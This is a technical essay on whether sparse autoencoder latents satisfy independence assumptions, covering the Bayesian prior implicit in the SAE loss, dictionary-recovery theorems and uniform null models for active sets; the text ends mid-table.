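# Do Sparse Autoencoder Latents Behave Like Independent Sparse Codes?

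## What does it mean for a sparse code to be independent?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a short list of active units from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions, and researchers try to work out what each unit stands for. Much work with SAEs treats each unit on a list as if it fired regardless of which others fire, and treats the lists for different inputs as separate draws from one distribution. These assumptions are convenient because, if they hold, researchers can study units one at a time, multiply two firing rates to get the rate at which both should fire by chance, and test an SAE on artificial data in which a separate coin flip switches each factor on or off. But "independent" covers several claims here, and most of them do not imply one another.

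### From activations to codes

A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and many vision models handle an image as patches. At each layer, the network holds one vector of d numbers per token or patch, called the activation, x. Single entries of x, or neurons, are usually hard to interpret because they often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features lie along directions that overlap.

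An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. It has m latents, usually with m much larger than d, and each latent i has its own direction dᵢ in the space of activations. The m directions together are the dictionary. An encoder turns the activation into a code z, a vector with one non-negative number per latent:

z = σ(Wx + b)

Here W and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the latents that are left, each multiplied by its value in the code, plus a constant vector c:

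x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

A latent fires, or is active, when its value is above zero. The active set S is the set of latents that fire on a given input, and L0 is the number of latents in S. A latent's firing rate is the fraction of inputs on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues used activations with 512 entries and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

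When m exceeds d, many different codes can give the same reconstruction, and the demand for sparsity is what narrows the choice. Training therefore minimises the average, over a large sample of activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, R(z) is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the trade-off between them. The obvious choice for R is L0 itself. The trouble, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere, which leaves gradient descent with nothing to follow. The variants in common use get around this in different ways:

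- The ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the code's entries (the L1 norm), which also shrinks the values of latents that should be active.
- The TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each input, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty.
- The BatchTopK SAE of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n·k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so that some inputs get more than k latents and others fewer.
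- The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes everything below it and penalises L0 directly, with an approximate gradient for the threshold.

The ReLU version now serves mainly as a baseline, according to Barez and colleagues.

### Three claims

Picture a spreadsheet with one row per input and one column per latent. Each row is a code.

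Claim A is that the latents within one code are mutually independent. Knowing any of the entries in a row gives no information about the rest:

P(z₁, z₂, …, zₘ) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(zₘ)

Claim B is that codes are i.i.d. across inputs, meaning independent and identically distributed. The rows are separate draws from one distribution P over whole codes:

P(z⁽¹⁾, z⁽²⁾, …, z⁽ᵀ⁾) = P(z⁽¹⁾) · P(z⁽²⁾) · … · P(z⁽ᵀ⁾)

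Claim B does not restrict what happens inside a row. It can fail because neighbouring rows resemble each other or because the distribution drifts over the course of a document, and how the tokens are sampled affects both. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard SAE training assumes this claim. It also points out that, if the claim holds, the L0 values of successive tokens must be independent draws from one fixed distribution too.

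Claim C is that active sets are uniform. Every set of k latents out of m is equally likely, and no other set occurs:

P(S) = 1 / (m choose k) if S has exactly k members, and 0 otherwise

This is a claim about which latents fire, and it leaves their strengths open.

A toy example with four latents shows how much the claims differ. Suppose an active latent always has the value 1, so the active set determines the whole code. The table gives six rules for producing active sets. Claims A and C are about a single token from a randomly chosen document, and claim B is about the run of tokens.

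| Rule | A | B | C | Latents 1 and 2 fire together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin for each latent, with new flips for every token | holds | holds | fails | 1/4 |
| Pick one of the six pairs at random, anew for every token | fails | holds | holds | 1/6 |
| Pick {1, 2} or {3, 4} at random, anew for every token | fails | holds | fails | 1/2 |
| Flip four coins at the start of a document and reuse the result for every token in it | holds | fails | fails | 1/4 |
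| Pick one of the six pairs at the start of a document and reuse it for every token in it | fails | fails | holds | 1/6 |
| Pick at random among the eight sets of even size (empty, six pairs, all four), anew for every token | fails | holds | fails | 1/4 |

Under all six rules, every latent has a firing rate of 1/2 and the average L0 is 2, so we can't distinguish the rules by the two numbers people most often report about an SAE's sparsity.

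No row has both A and C because the two claims contradict each other in all but trivial cases. Under claim C, the number of active latents is always k, so its variance is zero. Under claim A, the variance of that number is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all latents, where pᵢ is the firing rate of latent i, and this sum is zero only if every latent is either always on or always off. Assuming both independent latents and uniform active sets of a fixed size is therefore a contradiction, although often a mild one. The two claims are still closely related. If latents fire independently at equal rates, restricting to the inputs on which exactly k of them fire gives the uniform model, from which exact chance formulas for overlap and co-occurrence follow.

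The same argument applies to TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE has k active latents on practically every input because, as Gao and colleagues note, the k largest values are almost always positive. Claim A is therefore strictly false for its codes, regardless of the network being studied. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, and Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAE activated a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. However, BatchTopK slightly violates claim B during training, since the inputs in a batch compete for the same n·k places. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this competition and removes the dependence it caused between inputs.

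Claims A and B also interact in a way the table doesn't show. Suppose that latents 1 and 2 fire independently within any one document, each firing on 90% of tokens in legal texts and 10% in recipes. In a pool with equal numbers of tokens from both, each latent fires on 50% of tokens, so independence predicts that they fire together on 25%, but they actually do so on 41%. Claim A holds within each document and fails in the pool only because the documents do not share one distribution. Measured dependence between latents is therefore always relative to the text it was measured on.

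### Sparse codes can be dependent

A code with very few active latents need not be close to independent. For example, in *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations*, Bénichou and Saito study the spike process, a vector of n entries in which one entry, chosen uniformly at random, equals 1 and all others equal 0. This is as sparse as a nonzero code can be. The spike process satisfies claim C with k = 1, and it also satisfies claim B if each vector is drawn independently.

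Its coordinates are nevertheless dependent, because a spike in one rules out a spike in any other. Each coordinate equals 1 with probability 1/n, so two independent coordinates would both equal 1 with probability 1/n². Here that probability is zero, so any two coordinates have covariance −1/n² and correlation −1/(n − 1).

With four coordinates, that correlation is −1/3, which is easy to detect. With 16,384, the dictionary size that Bussmann and colleagues used on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, it is about −0.00006, and a test on pairs would need an enormous sample to find it. But the dependence across the whole vector does not shrink as n grows. It is usually measured by mutual information, the gap in bits between the true joint distribution and the product of the separate ones, which is zero only under mutual independence. For the spike process it equals (n − 1) · log₂(n/(n − 1)), which is 1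 bit for n = 2 and 1.25 bits for n = 4, and rises towards log₂ e ≈ 1.44 bits as n grows. If the coordinates fired independently at rate 1/n, exactly one of them would fire on about 37% of draws for large n, and 1.44 bits is the information gained on learning that the count is always one. The dependence in the spike process comes entirely from this fixed count. It is negligible for predicting one latent from another when n is large, but a model of how many latents fire has to include it.

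Bénichou and Saito prove that for n > 2, no invertible linear transformation makes the coordinates of the spike process independent. They also show that sparsity and independence can favor different coordinates. Among all rotations and reflections of the spike process with n of 5 or more, the original coordinates are the least dependent, but they are tied with another set in which every entry of every vector is nonzero. For two independent numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1, turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the representation sparser by their measure but destroys the independence. So penalizing a lack of sparsity is not the same as penalizing dependence, and a low L0 is not evidence for claim A.

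Accurate reconstruction from a sparse code is also not evidence that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, but it would have no interesting structure.

### Degrees and kinds of dependence

Statisticians distinguish three conditions that people informally group under the term "uncorrelated latents". Two latents are uncorrelated if the average of their product equals the product of their averages. They are pairwise independent if the value of one gives no information about the other. A code is mutually independent, as claim A requires, only if no group of latents gives any information about the rest.

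Zero correlation is the weakest of the three. *The Generalized Spike Process, Sparsity, and Statistical Independence* (Saito) analyses a spike whose height follows a standard normal distribution, so it is equally likely to be negative or positive. Any two coordinates are uncorrelated because each has an average of zero and so does their product, yet a spike in one still rules out a spike in the other. SAE codes are non-negative, so their values cannot cancel in this way, and latents that exclude each other always have negative covariance. If we record only whether each latent fires, zero correlation and pairwise independence are equivalent.

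Latents can be pairwise independent and still violate claim A. In the last row of the toy table, each pair of latents fires together on exactly 1/4 of tokens, as separate coin flips would. Any three latents are also independent of one another, but together they determine the fourth, because the number that fire must be even. A trained SAE is unlikely to follow a parity rule, but the example shows a limit of most studies of dependence. They count pairs, which can refute claim A but cannot establish it.

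The value of a latent can be written as zᵢ = sᵢaᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if not, and aᵢ is its strength when it fires. Latents may depend on each other through the s values, the a values, or both. In Saito's process, all the dependence is in the spike's position, and its height is independent of its position. If we add to the coin-flip rule from the table that latents 1 and 2 have the same random strength whenever both fire, all the dependence is in the strengths. Every statistic based on active sets is then consistent with perfect independence, even though claim A is false.

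The boundary between whether a latent fires and how strongly it fires is partly a design choice. In a ReLU SAE, lowering a latent's bias to remove weak false activations also lowers its value on inputs where it should fire. Rajamanoharan and colleagues added the JumpReLU threshold so that deciding which latents are active no longer distorts their strengths. Changing the threshold changes which latents are active, and therefore any measurement of which latents fire together.

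### Features and latents

All of this applies to any list of sparse variables, and an SAE involves two such lists, features and latents. Features are the properties that the studied network represents or, in artificial data, the known factors that generated the data. Latents are the units that the SAE learned. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, use the word to mean just an entry in the SAE's hidden layer. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign of the former. Either way, only latents can be measured directly in a real network, and the dependence among them need not match the dependence among features.

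One feature can appear as several dependent latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) shows that language models represent some concepts as curves or surfaces instead of single directions. The days of the week, for instance, lie on a cycle. An SAE may cover such a shape with a small group of latents that fire together, or with many latents that each cover one stretch of it and so tend not to fire together. Both patterns violate claim A, even though only one concept is involved. A simpler case is a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent cannot go below zero, so the SAE needs two latents pointing in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues find many such pairs among latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens.

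Independent features can also yield dependent latents. Suppose a network's features fired independently and a TopK SAE had learned a perfect latent for each. When more than k features were present, the SAE would keep only the k strongest latents active, so a latent's chance of firing would depend on which other features were present.

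## Where does the independence assumption come from?

Claims A, B and C come with two pieces of mathematics that SAE research inherited, and researchers seldom defend the claims as facts about language or images. The first piece is the loss function, which contains a probability model of codes under a Bayesian interpretation. The second is a family of theorems about when a dictionary can be recovered from sparse data, and most of these theorems assume random active sets.

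### The probability model in the loss

SAEs descend from sparse coding. In *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*, Olshausen and Field (1996) described patches of natural images as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. They found the code for each patch by solving a separate optimisation problem. An SAE instead computes the code in one pass through an encoder, but its loss has the same form. In a 1997 follow-up, Olshausen and Field derived that loss from an explicit probability model, and the derivation carries over to SAEs.

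The model first says how activations arise. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the directions d₁, …, dₘ, and ignore the constant vector c. Suppose that the activation for input t is Dz⁽ᵗ⁾ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every entry, independent across inputs. Then

P(x⁽ᵗ⁾ | z⁽ᵗ⁾) ∝ exp(−‖x⁽ᵗ⁾ − Dz⁽ᵗ⁾‖² / 2σ²)

The model also needs a prior, a distribution over codes before anyone has seen the activations. Take one in which the probability of a set of codes falls exponentially with their total sparsity penalty:

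P(z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᵀ⁾) ∝ exp(−(λ/2σ²) · [R(z⁽¹⁾) + … + R(z⁽ᵀ⁾)])

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the codes given the activations is proportional to the product of these two expressions, taken over all inputs. The negative logarithm of that product is, up to a constant,

(1/2σ²) · Σₜ [‖x⁽ᵗ⁾ − Dz⁽ᵗ⁾‖² + λR(z⁽ᵗ⁾)]

This is the SAE loss multiplied by a positive number. For a fixed dictionary, the codes with the lowest loss are therefore the most probable codes given the activations (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate).

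The independence comes from the sum in the prior. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the prior equals P(z⁽¹⁾) · … · P(z⁽ᵀ⁾), with the same function P for every input, which is claim B. Lubana and colleagues prove this claim for ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Their corollary that L0 is also i.i.d. follows because L0 is computed from the code.

Whether the latents within a code are also independent depends on the penalty. The L1 penalty is z₁ + … + zₘ, so its exponential splits again into one factor per latent. This gives a strong form of claim A, because every latent has the same distribution. The L0 penalty is also a sum over latents, adding one for each active latent. For TopK, the prior is the same for all codes with exactly k active latents. Lubana and colleagues work out the prior for each variant, and the table restates their results in terms of the three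 claims.

| SAE | Prior within one code | Claims in the prior |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Latents are independent, all with the same exponential distribution | A and B |
| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | Latents fire independently, all at the same rate | A and B |
| TopK | Every set of k latents is equally likely | B and C |
| BatchTopK | Sets of equal size are equally likely, and the average size is k | B, approximately |

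For JumpReLU, Lubana and colleagues describe drawing a random number of active latents and then choosing a set of that size uniformly at random. If the prior gives zero a positive probability, this two-stage process is equivalent to deciding independently whether each latent is active. The entry for BatchTopK is approximate because the derivation replaces the fixed number of active latents per batch with a condition on the average number, so the latents active on one input no longer limit how many can be active on the others.

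These priors do not literally describe codes. An exponential distribution gives probability zero to the value zero, so a code drawn from the L1 prior has all m latents active. Codes are sparse only when we choose the most probable code for each input x. If there is a single latent with a unit-length direction, and y is the component of x along that direction, the loss is lowest at z = max(0, y − λ/2), so every input with y below λ/2 gets a zero.

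### Shuffled patches, same loss

The same calculation works for images, with patches in place of tokens. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) carry it out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. They also show that the loss is symmetric across patches. Reordering the activations of all patches in an image, and their codes in the same way, does not change the loss, because the same squared errors and penalties are added in a different order.

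A standard SAE loss is therefore the same for an image and a scrambled version of it. Mencattini and colleagues compare this with human vision, in which recognising a tree helps us see the green region next to it as foliage and not grass. Each patch's activation may already carry information about the rest of the image, since the vision model mixes patches, but the loss has no term through which one patch's code could affect the code chosen for its neighbour.

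Invariance to order is weaker than independence, however. If a coin with an unknown bias is flipped many times, every ordering of the results is equally likely, but the flips are dependent because early results are evidence about the bias. Similarly, reordering the inputs in a BatchTopK batch changes nothing, even though which latents stay active for one input depends on the other inputs. The proposition therefore shows that the loss doesn't depend on position, but the independence of the prior needs the separate argument from the sum.

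### How much does the prior matter?

A prior gives some codes more weight than others, but it rules out few of them, and the data can outweigh it. Suppose two latents have orthogonal directions of unit length, and every activation contains either both features at strength 3 or neither. With an L1 penalty and λ = 1, the MAP code has both latents at 2.5 or both at 0. The latents are therefore perfectly dependent across these codes, even though they are independent under the prior.

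Summed over a dataset, an L1 or L0 penalty depends only on how often and how strongly each latent fires. Two latents that fire on the same input add the same total penalty as two that fire at the same strengths on different inputs. The term "independence prior" can therefore mislead, because for a given dictionary the penalty does not discourage dependence between latents.

Researchers had seen dependent codes from this loss well before SAEs. Garrigues and Olshausen (2007), in *Learning Horizontal Connections in a Sparse Coding Model of Natural Images*, reported that the coefficients of image patches remain strongly dependent, contrary to the model's assumption. They added a term for each pair of coefficients to the prior over which ones are active. After training on natural images, these terms favoured joint activity for some pairs of neighbouring dictionary elements and discouraged it for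 others. Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural Signal Statistics and Sensory Gain Control*, had found a related pattern in both images and sounds. The responses of two linear filters could be nearly uncorrelated while the spread of one grew with the size of the other. Their filters were not sparse codes, but the result is another case of dependence with little correlation. Lubana and colleagues also note that recordings from whole populations of neurons later led neuroscience researchers to question the view that units fire independently and have one meaning each.

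The prior has more influence once training can change the dictionary. In the example above, two latents represent the pair of features with a total L1 penalty of 6, ignoring shrinkage. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions could produce the same reconstruction with an L1 penalty of 3√2, or about 4.2. The L0 penalty would also fall from 2 to 1. So training can lower the loss by moving the dependence from the code into the dictionary. The resulting code looks less dependent, but one latent now represents two features.

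Trained SAEs also do not return MAP estimates, because the encoder can miss the code with the lowest loss for many activations. Mencattini and colleagues call the excess loss the amortisation gap. The loss also does not fully determine the prior. The derivation needs a noise level σ that appears nowhere in training, and changing σ changes the prior's scale. Doubling the length of every direction while halving every code halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the penalty has a definite meaning only once training fixes the lengths.

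For every SAE variant except TopK, the corollary about L0 implies something weaker than Lubana and colleagues take it to mean, which is that SAEs assume a roughly constant number of concepts per token. An i.i.d. prior allows L0 to jump at random between 20 and 60 from one token to the next. It excludes drift, such as an L0 that is typically 20 early in a document and 60 near the end. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this restriction applies only to the prior, and the encoder can still activate more latents on later tokens if the activations there contain more concepts.

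Lubana and colleagues prove a result that depends on a hard budget and the geometry of the activations, but not on the prior. If activations lie on a smooth surface with more than k local dimensions, an SAE with k active latents and low error must switch active sets between nearby points. With one fixed active set, its reconstructions all lie in a flat region of at most k dimensions. For example, if k = 1 and the activations fill a two-dimensional patch, one latent covers only a line, and covering the rest of the patch requires others.

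The most general objection is that any loss summed over samples has the same product form. Principal component analysis minimises a sum of squared errors, and researchers apply it to time series without assuming that successive measurements are independent. The SAE that minimises the average loss depends only on the pool of activations, not their order. Dependence between tokens makes a sample of a given size less informative about that pool, but it does not change the optimum. So even if claim B is false, that does not prove that training goes wrong.

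Even if we accept this objection, two dictionaries may reconstruct a pool of activations almost equally well while one of them splits a single object across several latents. The neighbouring patches contain evidence about which dictionary is better, but the standard loss does not take it into account. Mencattini and colleagues base their case mostly on this unused evidence. Whether its absence makes much difference to the learned features is an empirical question that the derivation cannot settle.

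### Recovery needs features to come apart

The other source of the independence assumption is older mathematics about whether dictionary learning can succeed. Suppose that activations are exactly Dz, with both the dictionary D and the codes z unknown. The dictionary is identifiable if only one D fits the data, apart from the order and scale of its columns. A recovery theorem also gives an algorithm that finds D.

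Either requires some variety in the active sets. Suppose features 1 and 2 always fire together and with equal strength. The data then depend on their directions d₁ and d₂ only through the sum d₁ + d₂, so for any vector v, the directions d₁ + v and d₂ − v fit the data equally well.

Letting the strengths vary does not always help. If each strength is +1 or −1, chosen by separate coin flips, the data consist of the four points ±d₁ ± d₂. A dictionary with the directions d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ produces the same points with one active latent instead of two, so a search for sparse codes will find this wrong dictionary.

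Independent firing rules this out, because if two features fire independently, each on 1% of inputs, then 99% of the inputs with feature 1 do not have feature 2. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved a version of this for dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions (m = d). In their model, each latent is active independently with probability θ, and the active values are drawn independently from one symmetric distribution. For θ between 1/d and a small constant, a number of samples proportional to d log d is enough, with high probability, to make the dictionary unique among those with codes at least as sparse.

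Their proof uses independence to ensure that the true codes are sparser than mixtures of them. The codes form a matrix with one row per latent and one column per sample, and any other dictionary that fits the data corresponds to mixing these rows. If two latents fire independently on 1% of samples each, a mixture of their rows is nonzero on about 1.99% of samples, so it is less sparse than the true rows. If the two latents always fire on the same samples, a mixture of their rows is typically nonzero on only 1%, so sparsity can't distinguish it from the true rows.

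Identifiability doesn't require full independence, though. Spielman and colleagues recall an earlier result that the dictionary is identifiable if every possible set of k latents occurs in k + 1 samples that are not degenerate. Beyond that, it doesn't matter how often each set occurs. With 100 latents and k = 5, this condition requires about 450 million samples. For random codes, the theorem's sample count is d log d, about 460 here, times an unspecified constant. Randomness makes it possible to learn the dictionary from a tiny fraction of the possible active sets.

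Finding the dictionary in a reasonable time requires stronger conditions. Spielman and colleagues' algorithm solves a series of linear programs to look for the sparse rows. Their guarantee requires on the order of d² log² d samples and at most about √d active latents per sample. They also prove that algorithms of this style fail with high probability when the codes are somewhat denser.

### Allowing superposition and arbitrary active sets

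A dictionary with m = d has no superposition. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013) allows m to exceed d, but it assumes claim C. It also requires the directions to be nearly orthogonal and the active values to have mean zero and magnitudes bounded away from zero.

Their algorithm links two samples if the inner product of their activations is large, which happens when the samples share a latent. When active sets are drawn uniformly, most pairs of samples that contain latent i share no other latent, so these samples form a tight cluster around dᵢ. The direction along which the cluster varies most is then an estimate of dᵢ. If latents i and j usually fired together, the samples in the cluster would share both, and the estimate could fall anywhere in the plane that dᵢ and dⱼ span.

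Agarwal and colleagues prove approximate recovery from on the order of m(log m + log d) samples, but only for k up to about the fourth root of d. Ignoring constant factors, that limit is 8 for activations with 4,096 entries, and the √d limit in the theorem of Spielman and colleagues would be 64. SAEs often use values of k well above both limits.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, asked how much randomness is needed. In their model, an adversary can choose any active sets of up to k latents for most samples. A small fraction β of samples has random active sets, which the adversary may look at before choosing the others. The algorithm has no labels showing which samples have random active sets.

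The adversary's samples can ruin methods that rely on averages. If the adversary makes a group of latents fire together most of the time, an average over the data may point along the sum of their directions instead of any single one. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan avoid this by testing each candidate direction separately. When active values are +1 or −1, the inner product of a true dictionary direction with an activation is close to ±1 if that latent is active and close to 0 if it is not. A false candidate also produces values in between, or fails a further check. With this test, they prove recovery in polynomial time for k up to roughly √d, ignoring logarithms and factors that grow with m/d. A smaller β increases the number of samples required but doesn't reduce the permitted k or the accuracy.

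So active sets can be almost arbitrary in aggregate, as long as a few samples separate the latents. In the split zᵢ = sᵢaᵢ, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan let the s values depend on each other but still assume that the a values are independent of each other and of the active set. The a values are also symmetric around zero, as in the model of Spielman and colleagues, so any two latents are uncorrelated even if they always fire together. SAE latents are never negative, and those that tend to fire together usually have positively correlated values, so none of these guarantees applies directly to them.

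### How little variety is enough?

For values of ±1, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also give a condition that does not require random samples. The dictionary is identifiable if every set of three latents is active together in at least a small share of samples, although their method for finding it may take exponential time. They show with a small example that the condition on pairs is not sufficient.

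Take four orthogonal directions A₁ to A₄ of unit length. In every sample exactly two are active, each of the six pairs is equally likely, and the values are ±1. Now define another four directions:

B₁ = ½(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄)
B₂ = ½(A₁ + A₂ − A₃ − A₄)
B₃ = ½(A₁ − A₂ − A₃ + A₄)
B₄ = ½(A₁ − A₂ + A₃ − A₄)

These are also orthogonal, and each sum or difference of two A directions equals a sum or difference of two B directions. For instance, A₁ + A₂ = B₁ + B₂ and A₂ + A₃ = B₁ − B₃. The two dictionaries produce exactly the same data with the same sparsity, so no algorithm can determine which is the true one.

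Apart from the random signs, this is the toy rule from the previous section that satisfies claims B and C. Uniformity therefore does not by itself make a dictionary identifiable. It helps in larger problems because it produces many different active sets, but two active latents out of four give too few. SAEs avoid this particular problem because the B dictionary needs negative latent values, which SAEs do not allow, to produce points such as A₂ + A₃.

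The condition on triples is hard to meet for a large SAE. With 16,384 latents and 50 active at a time, any given triple would be active together about once in 37 million tokens if active sets were drawn uniformly. In real text, features from three different languages may never be active on the same token. In that case the theorem no longer applies, though recovery may still succeed.

### Low co-occurrence in place of a probability model

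Theory written for SAEs has moved away from random codes. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, treat activations as sums of features with non-negative strengths and assume no distribution over them. They require four things:

- Each activation contains at most a small, fixed number of features.
- A feature has substantial strength, on average, when it is present.
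- The feature directions are nearly orthogonal.
- Features seldom co-occur.

Chen and colleagues measure the last of these by taking, for each pair of features i and j, the share of inputs containing i that also contain j. The largest such share is ρ, which must be far below 1/√m, where m is the number of features. Under these conditions, they prove that the features are identifiable up to a small error, even if the number of features is not known in advance. Their definition of identifiability allows another dictionary to split a feature into several.

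This condition sets an upper bound on co-occurrence, while Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's condition sets a lower bound on the co-occurrence of triples. Uniformly random active sets can satisfy both, because every triple eventually occurs and no pair occurs often.

Features can fire independently and still exceed the ceiling of 1/√m, which is 0.8% for 16,384 features. Under independence, the share of feature i's inputs that contain feature j equals j's firing rate, so one feature that fires on more than 0.8% of inputs is enough to break the condition. The dense latents of Sun and colleagues fire on over a tenth of tokens, so they would far exceed the ceiling if they correspond to single features. Hierarchies break the condition in another way. Every input about a golden retriever is also about a dog, so the share for that pair is 100%.

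The theorem also does not guarantee that features that always fire together can be recovered separately. Chen and colleagues prove uniqueness only among dictionaries that meet all their conditions, including low co-occurrence. A dictionary that represents two such features separately violates that condition, but one that merges them may meet all the conditions, in which case the merged dictionary would be the correct one under the theorem.

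Chen and colleagues tested the threshold by training an SAE with 2,048 latents on synthetic data with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active features per input. The share of features that the SAE recovered fell sharply as ρ approached 1/√m, which is 6.25% here. They also prove that their own training method recovers every feature, but only for a simplified SAE. The proof assumes that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors, the biases stay fixed, and the output is so small that the latents do not influence one another during training. Chen and colleagues note that this last simplification removes a useful effect. In an ordinary SAE, once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains it, so other latents are less likely to learn it again.

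Researchers have been slower to drop the assumption from simulations than from theorems. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) made each feature zero or nonzero independently in its main experiments, though it also tried correlated features. Data with independent features are easy by the standard of Chen and colleagues. If each input has three of 256 features active, and every set of three is equally likely, any feature is active on 2/255, or 0.8%, of the inputs where another is active, which is an eighth of their threshold. An SAE could recover every feature from such data and still fail on features that often occur together.

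## What would be seen if active sets were drawn uniformly?

The simplest complete model of an SAE's active sets combines claims B and C. Each input's active set is drawn independently, and every set of k latents out of m is equally likely. Few researchers would expect a trained SAE to behave like this, but the model is useful as a null model, showing what chance alone would produce. All its predictions come from counting sets. The numbers below use m = 16,384 and k = 64.

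### Counting sets

There are (m choose k) possible active sets, and (m − 1 choose k − 1) of them contain a given latent. Dividing the second number by the first gives the firing rate, k/m. Similarly, (m − 2 choose k − 2) sets contain a given pair of latents, and dividing this by (m choose k) gives the joint firing probability in the table.

| Quantity | Formula | m = 16,384, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
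| Firing rate of a latent | k/m | 0.39% |
| Probability that two given latents fire together | k(k − 1)/(m(m − 1)) | 15.0 in a million |
| Correlation between the firing of two latents | −1/(m − 1) | −0.00006 |
| Average number of latents that two inputs share | k²/m | 0.25 |
| Probability that two inputs share no latent | (m − k choose k)/(m choose k) | 77.8% |
| Bits needed to name an active set | log₂(m choose k) | 599.8 |

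The correlation between two latents follows from the fixed number that fire on each input. Let v be the variance of one firing indicator (1 if the latent fires, 0 if not) and c the covariance of two. The m indicators always add up to k, so the variance of their sum, mv + m(m − 1)c, is zero, and the correlation c/v is −1/(m − 1). This doesn't depend on k, so the spike process, with k = 1, has the same correlation. If the latents were exactly independent, a pair would fire together on an average of 15.3 inputs per million instead of 15.0. Detecting that difference for a single pair at two standard errors would take about a billion inputs.

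For the overlap between two inputs, take the active set of one input as given. The other input then draws k latents from m, of which k are in the given set, so the number they share follows a hypergeometric distribution:

P(j shared) = (k choose j) · (m − k choose k − j) / (m choose k)

In the example, 78% of input pairs share no latent, 19.6% share one, 2.4% share two, and about one pair in 500 shares three or more. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the average overlap, k²/m, to set a chance level for the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. This chance level is k/(2m − k). It is 0.067 in that paper, where about one latent in eight is active, and 0.002 in the example.

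The 600 bits come from counting how many it takes to list the active latents. Naming one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, so listing 64 of them takes 896. Their order doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves log₂(64!), or 296 bits. This gives 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰, possible active sets, so under the uniform model no set should ever occur twice, and a single exact repeat on two unrelated inputs would refute the model.

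The same number makes it infeasible to meet the previous section's condition that every set of k latents occur in k + 1 samples. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves a guarantee for uniform active sets that requires a similar number of samples. If no two different k-sparse codes give the same activation, (k + 1)/β · (m choose k) samples are enough to make the dictionary identifiable with probability at least 1 − β.

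### Averages that test very little

In a TopK SAE, the average joint firing count per pair of latents matches the uniform model's prediction of 15 per million inputs however structured the codes are, so it can't be used to test the model. Each input has 64 active latents, which form 2,016 pairs, so a million inputs produce about 2 billion joint firings. Dividing these by the 134 million possible pairs gives an average of 15.

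The spread of co-firing counts across pairs is the informative measure. Under the uniform model, these counts have a standard deviation of about 3.9. There are so many pairs that, by chance alone, about 40 would never fire together in a million inputs, and about nine would fire together at least 40 times. One extreme pair picked from the full list is therefore weak evidence of structure, while thousands of them would be strong evidence.

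The average overlap between two inputs drawn independently from the same distribution depends only on the latents' firing rates, so it can't show whether the latents within a code are independent. A latent i with firing rate pᵢ is active on both inputs with probability pᵢ², and the average overlap is the sum of pᵢ² over all latents. This sum is smallest, at k²/m, when all rates are equal.

Unequal firing rates can greatly increase the overlap between active sets. Suppose that 128 of the 16,384 latents each fire on a quarter of inputs, and the others split the remaining firings equally, so that the average L0 is still 64. If all latents fire independently, two inputs share about 8 latents on average, compared with 0.25 under equal rates, and only about one pair of inputs in 4,000 shares none. A large overlap therefore refutes equal firing rates but doesn't test claim A.

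### A ladder of null models

A measurement that rules out uniform active sets may still be compatible with a slightly richer model, so it helps to order the models from simplest to richest and check which ones each observation excludes.

| Null model | Observation that rejects it | Observation it can accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sets of size k | L0 differs between inputs, or firing rates differ between latents | L0 is the same on every input |
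| Independent firing at equal rates | Firing rates differ, or L0 varies much more or less than chance allows | L0 is between 48 and 80 on about 95% of inputs in the example |
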